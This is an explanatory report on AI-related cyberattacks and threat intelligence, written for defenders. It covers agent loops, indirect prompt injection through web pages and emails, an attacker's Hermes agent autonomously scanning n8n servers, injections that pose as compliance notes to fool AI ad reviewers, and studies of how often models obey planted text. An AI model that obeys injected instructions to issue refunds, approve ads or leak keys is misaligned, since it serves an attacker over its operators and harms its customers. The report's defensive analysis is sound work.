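# AI-specific attacker techniques and how to use threat intelligence about them: prompt injection campaigns, automated vulnerability scanning and agent-driven lateral movement

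## Agents, attackers and the vocabulary of threat intelligence

AI-specific attacker techniques rely on AI agents to break into computer systems. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Attackers plant text that hijacks other people's agents. They also run their own agents to find weaknesses, break in and move from the first compromised system or account to others (lateral movement). Threat intelligence is analysed evidence about attackers and their methods that defenders can act on. Security teams developed it to track human intruders and the software they use, and since 2025 they have had to extend it to cover both uses of agents.

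### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent acts on its answer and continues working. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) uses a definition written jointly by six national cyber agencies. It describes an agent as a language model combined with external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows, which together can work towards a loosely specified objective without continuous human intervention. The code, instructions and tools around the model are called its scaffold.

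*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives the user a final answer, which ends the loop.

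Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from a web page that the agent opened at step three is still in the prompt at step ninety, unless the scaffold has condensed the conversation to save space. Codex users can also add their own tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that limits which files and networks a command can reach, but the sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

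The most useful by-product of the loop for a defender is the tool-call log, which records each tool the agent used, its inputs, its result and the identity under which the agent acted.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and needs no access to the agent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

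David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn web developers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, also inserts commands where a database query expects data. Developers can prevent it because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart whatever the attacker types. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the stranger's CV. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should limit the damage it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is slightly less pessimistic. It lists the separation of instructions from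 data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

Model developers try to draw this line by labelling each stretch of the prompt with a role, such as user or tool output, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained small classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Only the label varied, so the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then gave the models text that read like a user's message but was labelled as tool output. In one model, the style outweighed the label, and the classifier assigned an 88% probability to the text being a user's.

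The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues suspect that models which score well on injection benchmarks have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks, since human testers who vary their approach still succeed nearly every time. The models they attacked date from 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the explanation may well hold for longer because current models still receive all their input in one stream.

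### Three situations

Agents can be involved in an attack in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence and defences. Suppose Calder Freight, a fictional shipping company, runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up shipments and issues refunds.

- An attack on the victim's agent: a criminal emails Calder a delivery query with hidden text that makes the agent reveal the secret key it uses to reach its model provider. The criminal wanted something that belonged to the agent itself, and now has it.
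- An attack through the victim's agent: hidden text in another email makes the agent pay a refund into the criminal's bank account. The agent is only the means here, and its permission to issue refunds does the work.
- An attack by the attacker's own agent: a criminal points an agent at Calder's network, where it finds an unpatched server, breaks in and collects passwords for the next machine. Calder's own agent plays no part, and the company would be just as exposed if it used no AI at all.

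Prompt injection can start either of the first two attacks, but they leave evidence in different places. A stolen key shows up in the agent's records and later in the provider's bills. A fraudulent refund shows up in the payment system, where it looks like any other refund. Security engineers call an agent misused this way a confused deputy, meaning a trusted component that a less privileged outsider has tricked into using its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that modifies contracts and approves payments for an attacker while the audit logs look legitimate, because a trusted identity performed every action. When the attacker supplies the agent, Calder's servers and network hold the evidence of what it did. The model provider has the attacker's prompts, unless the attacker runs the model on their own hardware, in which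 case only the attacker has them.

Real operations combine the three. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group, which the company tracks as GTG-50020, that injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and obtained the keys it held for several model providers. The group used the stolen keys to run its own attack agents against that vendor and unrelated targets, then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

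### From assistant to operator

Attackers first used chatbots for help with malicious code or phishing pages, and carried out the attacks themselves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) trace several of the later stages. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented LAMEHUG, malware that got its commands from a language model while running. Later that year, intruders in the s1ngularity attack hijacked their victims' own agents to manage the theft of data. In September 2025 Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose agents did 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, though only against small, weakly defended networks. By August 2026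 Anthropic had disrupted operations by spies, criminals and a lone hacktivist. In these operations, agents broke into several victims' systems in parallel, for hours or days, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

Attackers' use of their own agents is better documented than their hijacking of other people's. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts the extensive academic literature on attacking AI systems with the relatively few incidents documented in practice, and notes that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model. Hijacking may be less documented partly because a hijacked agent comes to light only if its owner notices, whereas a model provider can read the sessions of an attacker who uses its service. Anthropic's cases are also biased, because the company sees only misuse of Claude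 and chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

### Tactics, techniques, procedures and indicators

Analysts describe an attacker's behaviour in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines a tactic as the reason for an action, a technique as the way to achieve the tactic and a procedure as the specific implementation. An intruder who wants passwords is pursuing the tactic that MITRE calls credential access. Extracting stored passwords from a computer is one technique for this. The procedure is what one intruder did on one machine, for instance using PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, to read passwords from the memory of the process that handles logins.

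An indicator is a specific trace of an attack, such as an internet address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Indicators are easy to share and search for, but they go stale quickly. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks what a defender can detect by how hard it is for an attacker to replace. Hashes are at the bottom, because changing a single bit of a file produces an unrelated hash. Internet addresses come next, then domain names, which the attacker has to register and host. Above those are the distinctive marks that an attacker's software leaves on networks and machines, and then the software itself, which takes time to replace and learn. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are at the top, because an attacker who is detected by behaviour has to learn to work differently.

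AI has made the indicators at the lower levels of the pyramid even easier for attackers to change. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the detections stopped. Publishing a new hash therefore hinders such a group very little, and a new malware signature not much more. Mittelsteadt and colleagues compare agents with computer worms, which run the same playbook on every machine they infect, so a single patch or signature can stop them all. An agent that adapts at each step need not repeat itself. The researchers expect such agents to vary their tactics as well, which would make the top of the pyramid easier to change too.

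That last point is a forecast, and the cases so far give it limited support. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used familiar means, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, but worked faster and against more victims at once. GTG-20006 could rebuild its malware at will, but it kept its access by registering its own devices in victims' accounts and stole mail by exporting mailboxes in bulk. A defender who watches for an unfamiliar device followed by a bulk export does not need to know which version of the malware came first.

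### ATT&CK, ATLAS and detection rules

Two companies may describe the same behaviour in different words, so defenders need a common catalogue. MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to document what intruders do on corporate Windows networks, and has since extended it to other operating systems, cloud services and mobile phones. Its staff base the entries mainly on public incident reports and update them twice a year. Defenders use ATT&CK to label what they have seen, compare attackers and find behaviour they cannot detect.

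ATLAS is ATT&CK's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists sixteen tactics, fourteen of which link to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it. Under lateral movement, ATLAS describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly hold more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that a project with industry partners contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. MITRE draws on realistic demonstrations by security testers as well as observed attacks, so an entry does not prove that a criminal has used the technique. MITRE marks each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

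Detection content is separate from both catalogues and consists of the rules, queries and models that turn logs into alerts. A detection rule states a condition, and a program alerts an analyst when the logs match it. In *Summiting the Pyramid*, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) call a rule accurate if it misses few attacks and raises few false alarms, and robust if it stays accurate when attackers change how they carry out a technique. They advise first looking for signs that appear however someone performs the technique, then adding exceptions for harmless activity.

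Calder could write a rule that fires when the agent reads a message from outside and then sends a refund to a bank account new to that customer. This rule does not depend on the message's wording. A rule that flags any email containing a known injection phrase would soon fail, because an attacker can keep rewording the phrase. The refund rule will sometimes flag an honest customer who has changed banks, and it works only if the tool-call log records both steps.

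### The defender's work in order

Calder's security team would take a new report about attacks on customer-service agents through these steps:

1. Collect and judge. The team gathers reports from security companies, model providers and government agencies, and asks whether the writer saw an attack, reconstructed one or staged a demonstration.
2. Know the techniques. Someone has to understand how the attack works well enough to tell which steps the attacker needed and which were incidental.
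3. Map the behaviour. The team files each step under its ATT&CK or ATLAS entry, so that it can tell whether last month's report described the same thing under another name.
4. Update the risk model, the company's working estimate of which attacks could reach it, how likely they are and what they would cost. Refund fraud through an agent moves up Calder's list because its agent can pay refunds; an attack on coding agents may not matter to it.
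5. Write rules for the behaviour that now ranks highest, after checking that the logs contain the fields the rules need.
6. Test and respond. The team imitates the technique in a safe copy of the system, repairs the rules that stay silent, and rehearses what to do when one fires for real: suspend the agent, revoke its keys and preserve the tool-call log, which then becomes evidence for the next round of judging.

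## Collecting reports and judging how far to trust them

The evidence of an AI-driven attack is split between the model provider and the victim, and text planted for AI agents to read may sit on a web page that belongs to neither. A team like Calder Freight's therefore has to collect reports from several kinds of observer and know what each could not see.

### What each observer can see

Model developers can see what an attacker asked a model to do and which commands the agent ran, but often cannot tell what happened to the victim. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the targets of GTG-20006, the group it links to Russian state espionage, but that count includes organisations the group was only planning to attack as well as those it had scanned or broken into. In another case, criminals inside an energy company's systems claimed they could control the electric-car chargers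 in customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this only as their claim. A developer also chooses which of its own users' cases to publish, and it has a commercial reason to show its safeguards working. A larger sample, such as Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, depends less on a few striking cases but still covers only one company's models.

Incident responders examine the machines an attacker reached, so they can confirm a break-in and establish what the attacker took. The security company CrowdStrike linked an October 2026 campaign by a China-based group to ARTEX, an open-source tool whose agents test networks for weaknesses. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Responders rarely recover the attacker's prompts, so they usually have to infer an agent's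 involvement from the speed of the attack or traces of a known tool. They see only organisations that call them in or run their products, and many sell protection against the attacks they describe. Some also run honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers who scan widely but seldom those who choose their victims carefully.

Researchers who crawl the web can find text planted for agents and estimate when it appeared, but they cannot see whether any agent read or obeyed it. Some of what they find will be tests or jokes. Crawls for attack tools have a similar weakness. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles open to the public internet between June and late November 2026, of which 7,596 first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub. The count is good evidence that copies kept spreading after the removal. It is a poor measure of how many attackers there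 are, because researchers and authorised testers also run these consoles and a careful attacker would not leave one open.

Governments see the widest range of victims, because companies in many sectors report breaches to them, some under a legal duty. A breach report shows that data may have leaked, but the company often files it before anyone knows how the intruder got in. Agencies have no product to sell, but they issue warnings to make people act, and they tend to withhold victims' names and exact counts, which makes the warnings hard for outsiders to check.

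### A grading form

Calder's team can put five questions to any report, whoever wrote it:

1. What did the writer observe directly? Note whether the evidence came from the attacker's machine, the victim's or the model provider's.
2. What did the writer infer? Motives, the identity of the attacker and the use of AI often belong here, under words such as "likely" or "consistent with".
3. Did anyone confirm a victim? Keep separate counts of organisations that the attacker targeted, broke into and stole from.
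4. How much did the agent do without a human? Record the starting instruction, the steps that followed and the point where a person took over. "Unknown" is a common and acceptable answer.
5. Does a second source agree? It needs evidence of its own, and it may support only one of the report's claims.

The team should not add the answers up into a score, because a single number would hide differences in what a report supports. A report can be excellent evidence of a break-in but almost no evidence that an agent carried it out.

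### The Hermes and DeepSeek campaign

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published an unusually detailed account of an attacker's agent. A Chinese-speaking operator, who used the names knaithe and KnYuan, ran an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model and sent the agent instructions through Telegram.

Unit 42 could see the operation because the agent mistakenly exposed the operator's files. In response to a Telegram command, it started a simple file-sharing web server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone who found the address could read the operator's access keys, exploit scripts, target lists and command history. The directory also held logs of the agent's sessions, so Unit 42 could read the model's notes alongside the commands it ran.

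In a session from 7 May, the agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a published exploit and found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent estimated the number of exploitable servers as "probably 0" and looked for a more promising product. It compared how widely organisations had installed ten families of software, searched GitHub for popular new exploits and settled on n8n, a workflow automation tool with about 647,000 servers visible worldwide.

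The agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n servers in China, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The exploit needed an upload form open to anyone, but the only forms the agent found required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 additional servers without finding an open form, and the recovered log ends there.

The operator also attacked by hand, using ordinary scanners and scripts. In these attacks, the operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a gateway that companies use for remote access, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a programming notebook. Unit 42 confirmed no successful attacks on the nine web servers and three VPN gateways that the operator also targeted. In all, the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some by hand and some through the agent.

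The manual attacks and the agent's session need separate answers on the form:

| Question | The agent's session | The manual attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed directly | Commands and the model's notes, in session logs | Exploit scripts, target lists and command history |
| Inferred | The agent limited its sample to save computing costs; weaker targets would have fallen | The operator wanted to hijack login sessions; OpenAI's Codex may have helped with the exploits |
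| Confirmed victims | None | Data theft from three organisations; commands run on 11 servers |
| Done without a human | Every recovered step after the first instruction; any later instructions are missing | No step, as far as the evidence goes |
| Second source | None for the attacks themselves | None for the attacks themselves |

OpenAI staff told Unit 42 that the company's safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed the operator had used. This supports Unit 42's view that the operator tried Western models before relying on DeepSeek, but it doesn't help identify the victims.

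The count of three successes includes only data thefts. Running commands on someone else's server is also a break-in, and by that definition Unit 42 confirmed 14. Both counts are minimums, because the operator had deleted a list of hosts targeted in a further batch of attacks. Dividing them by 460 gives success rates of roughly 1% and 3%, but neither measures the agent's ability, because every confirmed success was manual.

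Unit 42's conclusions go further than its evidence. It calls the agent's workflow a functional, end-to-end capability and says the attacks failed by a narrow margin, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That may be true of an individual server, but the agent tried well over 100 across two products and got into none. The session does show that an agent can drop a failing attack, choose another product and continue with no recorded human instruction. With a better exploit, an agent this persistent might have compromised some of its targets.

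Palo Alto Networks has a commercial stake in the story, and its report ends with a list of recommended products. The operator had collected tools for seven flaws, one of which was in the company's own firewall software. Unit 42 reports that the code for that flaw could not work and that it found no sign that the operator had run it. This is plausible, but a researcher from outside the company would be a better source. Calder can act on the report without settling any of these points. If it runs n8n, it should install the updates and put its upload forms behind a login.

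### Errors in reading and retelling

A reader who counted articles instead of cases could record the Hermes campaign five times. Unit 42 has its own page on the case, and IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* adds an interview with Unit 42's research director, Andy Piazza. A security centre at the University of Texas at Austin retold the case in *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, and the website Braincap and an OECD incident database retold it too. All five rely on evidence from the same exposed server. Calder's team should keep one entry per case, list the articles under it and trace each claim back to whoever saw the evidence.

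Retelling also changed the facts. The OECD entry, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), is an AI-generated summary that says the hacker used the agent to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems. The agent scanned and tried to exploit them, but it compromised none. Braincap got this right but made the opposite mistake, attributing all 460 targets to the operator's manual work. The Texas centre wrote that the operator had sent one instruction and "walked away", but Unit 42 had only found one instruction, and there may have been others.

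CrowdStrike's count of organisations for ARTEX is 200 if it includes every attempt and nine if it includes only successes, so a headline could truthfully give either number. The Hacker News also cites Microsoft's finding that another group's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. That figure is a useful measure of the group's reach, but it is not a count of victims.

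A report of a "first" attack doesn't show how common such attacks are. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described the GTG-1002 operation as "what we believe is the first documented case" of a large attack that ran mostly without human intervention. This means only that Anthropic knew of no earlier documented case. The same applies to Google's claim of a first fully automated attack. Defenders need other evidence to judge frequency. Ten months after the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic found the same way of working among every class of attacker it had investigated, though the cases were hand-picked. Piazza told IT Brew in the summer that most of the AI attacks Unit 42 was seeing were "not very successful", but several governments have since reported a rise.

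### Official signals from Britain, Japan and the United States

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These are scaffolds, most prominently ARTEX, that developers built for authorised security testing and criminals have adopted. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for further activity.

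On the grading form, this counts as direct evidence of victims, from an agency that handles incidents itself. Neither account of the post includes a count, so outsiders cannot tell how steep the rise was or what share of the attempts succeeded. The NCSC regards the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so victims are more likely to recognise and report these attacks than those by a quieter agent. The publicity around ARTEX may also have taught more victims what to look for.

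Three weeks before the post, the agency's annual report warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was still to come. AI was helping vendors find and fix flaws much faster, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. This is consistent with the later post, because attacks using one family of tools can multiply before the total rises noticeably, and an annual report takes time to prepare. But it suggests that the NCSC's evidence was only weeks old when it published the post.

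Japan has the most precise numbers, but their connection to AI is the weakest. A table from the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, titled *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), shows 830 reports for the first 16 days of October 2026. Monthly reports had already risen from 166 in April to 303 in September, so the daily rate increased about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the total for the previous fiscal year at 1,256.

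The commission's notes give several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Companies have to report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones. A contractor and its client may both report the same event, so a break-in at one provider with 50 business customers could generate 51 reports. The commission files each report under the month in which it arrived, which may be well after the attack. Its figures are preliminary and leave out finance, telecommunications and public bodies, so the true total could also be higher. Xinhua's headline figure of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once because several companies included them in their separate totals.

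The regulator does not mention AI. The government's National Cybersecurity Office made that link on 26 October, when it judged that attackers had very probably used AI to research targets and break in. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) ("Similar cyberattacks may continue"), the office described attackers who searched web systems exhaustively and, once inside, went quickly for databases of personal information. An AI agent could behave this way, but so could an experienced human attacker with a conventional scanner. By November, the summary of Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) was describing many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", without saying that this was only probable.

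Kuramochi, chief technology officer of the Japanese security company LAC, offered another explanation on 6 October in 吉川 (2026), *不正アクセスなぜ急増 原因はAIか、それとも…… 専門家の見解は* ("Why the surge in unauthorised access?"). Kuramochi argued that companies' disclosures had bunched together in late September more than the attacks themselves had, and had found no public evidence that the attackers used AI agents or that one group was responsible. These remarks came too early to explain most of the 830 reports, but bunching may still account for some of them. On 9 October the government warned companies that handle personal data to check their web systems, and some may have discovered and reported older break-ins as a result. The surge in reports is well documented, but we don't know what share of it agents caused.

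The American warning is the most specific about tools. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, the FBI drew on victims' reports and its own investigations to describe campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term implies nothing about the strength of the attackers' models. The FBI did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted, who was responsible or how many incidents there had been. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had reported "numerous incidents" earlier that week, but The Hacker News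 points out that CISA did not separate attempts from break-ins.

The British and American agencies each receive reports from victims in their own country, so their agreement that attackers are using ARTEX and similar frameworks is stronger evidence than one agency repeating the other's report. The two are not fully independent, since they use the same name for these tools and probably exchange information. Both also say that attackers now work faster and at larger scale but exploit the same weaknesses as before.

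The FBI lists signs of an agent at work, such as fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. A person with a good script could produce some of these, so they are evidence of AI use but not proof. The word "artex" in the label that a program sends when it contacts a website is stronger evidence, but an attacker can change the label at will. The announcement also lists many internet addresses, but many of them may since have passed to harmless users of the same cloud services, so the FBI advises defenders to check them against current evidence before blocking them. Calder's team could search its autumn logs for these addresses and, if it finds a match, look at what the visitor did next.

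## Prompt injection campaigns and poisoned agent tools

An attacker who plants text for other people's agents to read may never connect to the victim's network, so a defender has to look for evidence in the records of the agent that read the text.

### From planted text to a fraudulent refund

Suppose a customer of Calder Freight claims that a parcel arrived damaged and emails a link to a page of photographs. Calder's AI agent opens the page to check the claim. The customer is a criminal who has hidden a paragraph on the page saying that the claims department has already approved a refund and giving a bank account number.

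Calder has no record of the criminal planting the text, because it happened on someone else's server. The criminal could have put it in a comment in the page's code, in the labels that describe the page to search engines, or in the HTTP headers, the technical information a web server sends before each page. An email, a calendar invitation or a shared document would also have worked. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can inject instructions through the data or tools a model uses, possibly without direct input from the user.

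Calder's records begin when the agent fetches the page. The tool-call log should show the address, the time and the content returned. Calder needs to keep its own copy of that content because the page may soon change. In January 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang revisited pages where a web crawler had recorded injections the previous October. About a third of the instructions embedded in ordinary page elements were gone (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026).

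The scaffold then adds the page to the prompt, so the hidden paragraph appears alongside the customer's complaint and Calder's own instructions. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, the log shows a step that doesn't fit the task, such as a call to the refund tool from an agent that was checking photographs. The log won't show why the model chose that tool, so this mismatch may be the clearest sign of an injection.

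The harm depends on the agent's permissions. If a person has to approve refunds to new accounts, the attack stops at the approval queue, where it appears as a strange entry. Without that rule, the refund goes through, and an investigator can trace it back to the page only if the payment system and the tool-call log record the same session number. Sewani writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that an agent that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target.

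An agent without tools can still mislead the people who read its answers. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which an instruction hidden in an email's formatting took over the summary every time. The summarizer had no defences, so the test shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against a protected product.

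### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026, Google reported that its researchers had searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They then used the Gemini model to judge whether each match looked out of place and checked the results by hand, because most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

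Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each snapshot also contains a somewhat different set of pages, which could account for part of the rise if the counts are small.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and variants. Two reviewers separated real instructions from tutorials and news stories. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (named web servers) in the sample. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, turned up another 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387. The true number is certainly higher, because the search missed unfamiliar wording,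 most other languages and pages behind a login. A site can also show a clean page to crawlers and a poisoned one to agents.

More than half of these injections (8,469) were meant to make an agent produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted work, and 3,096 to expose bots, for instance by getting an automated job applicant to include a telltale word. Self-promotion accounted for 1,521, destructive commands for 157 and data theft for 13, with some injections in more than one category. Site owners had planted about four in five of the injections found in Common Crawl, usually to target programs that copy web content in bulk. The rare theft attempts and destructive commands mainly targeted customer-support agents like Calder's, which often have access to customer data and payments.

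Google found a similar mixture. One site owner tried to lure agents to a page that streamed text without end. Others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or change tone. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

A March 2026 study by Unit 42 is more alarming. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its detections, compared with about 1% in the count by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 used data from its own security monitoring and did not publish the number of pages behind its percentages. It also graded severity by what the injection's author wanted, regardless of its chance of success. A hidden line telling agents to delete their database counts as critical even on a site that no agent with a database is likely to visit. The study's text and charts also disagree in places. For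 example, attempts to get past AI content moderation are 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in the chart.

Unit 42 catalogued 22 techniques, some for hiding an instruction and others for persuading a model to follow it. Visible text was the most common form of delivery, at 37.8%, followed by text placed in HTML attributes (19.8% in Unit 42's text, 18.6% in its chart) and text hidden by the page's styling (16.9%). The persuasion methods varied less, with 85.2% of the injections relying on social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance check.

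Khodayari and colleagues, by contrast, found that people could not see 87% of the injections. They counted injections in HTTP headers (7,887), code comments, metadata and structured data as hidden because browsers do not display these. They used a browser to check visibility only for the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements. Unit 42's visible category includes small print at the foot of a page, which few visitors read. A scanner that looks only for hidden text would still miss more than a third of Unit 42's examples.

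Two counts from October 2026 suggest that site owners now often address AI agents openly but seldom try to hijack them through HTTP headers or llms.txt files. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers contained text for AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts among them. A week later, Signals Corps, the security company that published Andrews's work, reported two injection attempts across 113,457 sites in llms.txt files, which sites use to describe themselves to language models.

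These figures do not mean that header injections have declined since the earlier study, because Khodayari and colleagues counted every affected page and treated any header matching one of their phrases as an injection. Their count therefore includes a good deal of mischief aimed at scrapers. None of the scans covers private email or shared documents, where a criminal targeting Calder would probably plant the text.

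### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the affected pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

The format made a large difference. Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's plain text, 1.1% with the full HTML or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. Code and formatting can reveal that a passage is hidden, and plain text lacks those clues. The longer formats also overwhelmed some models. About a quarter of the runs with raw responses ended in an error, which shouldn't be counted as resisting the injection.

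Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of plain-text injections. The closed commercial models followed five injections in 800 runs across all formats. In six runs a model flagged the injection but still followed it, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that the agent ignored the instruction.

These rates do not predict what would happen to Calder. Most of the injections were crude, the models had no tools, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. But an attacker who targets one company can keep rewording the text, and Ye and colleagues report that human testers who do this still succeed nearly every time. At web scale, even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker, because one page can reach many agents with no extra work.

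### Attacks on AI reviewers

The clearest signs of criminal purpose come from cases where an AI system could have stopped the attacker from making money. In December 2025 Unit 42 found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to inject much the same message, an instruction for any AI reviewer to approve the advertisement because a compliance team had supposedly already validated it. The attacker hid the copies in many different ways so that even if a filter caught most of them, one could still reach the model.

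Unit 42 called this the first reported real-world injection designed to get past an AI ad reviewer, and knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed system. The page's author had labelled the attempts by technique in the code, as a tester might. But the page's purchase button worked and led to a shop, so the scam was probably real even if the injection was an experiment.

Security tools that use AI are targets for the same reason. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts found on the company's hosting service in March 2026. The scripts contained instructions meant to mislead Cloudflare's AI-based detection.

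This kind of attack exploits the reviewer's power to approve something without a second check, so it needs no payment tool or shell. It leaves a record of an approval that conflicts with other evidence, such as a low reputation score for the seller's domain or a burst of complaints from buyers. The submitted file, if the company keeps it, contains the instruction.

### Scattered pranks or campaigns

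A campaign is a set of attacks linked by a common operator, tooling or aim. Repeated wording looks like one such link. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections in their study into 363 templates and found that 54 templates covered 95% of cases. Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, examined ten live examples in April 2026 and argued that templates shared across domains suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

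In the larger dataset, much of the repetition seems to come from individual sites reusing their own text. Of the ten most common templates, four appeared on a single host each, and eight on no more than 15. In most of these cases, a site owner had put the same line on hundreds of pages. The other two templates were widespread. One demanded random numbers and appeared on 373 hosts. The other told the agent to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely and appeared on 1,018 hosts, with nearly all the copies apparently in a header with the same name. A shared server configuration or a single operator could explain that pattern, but the aim was to annoy scrapers.

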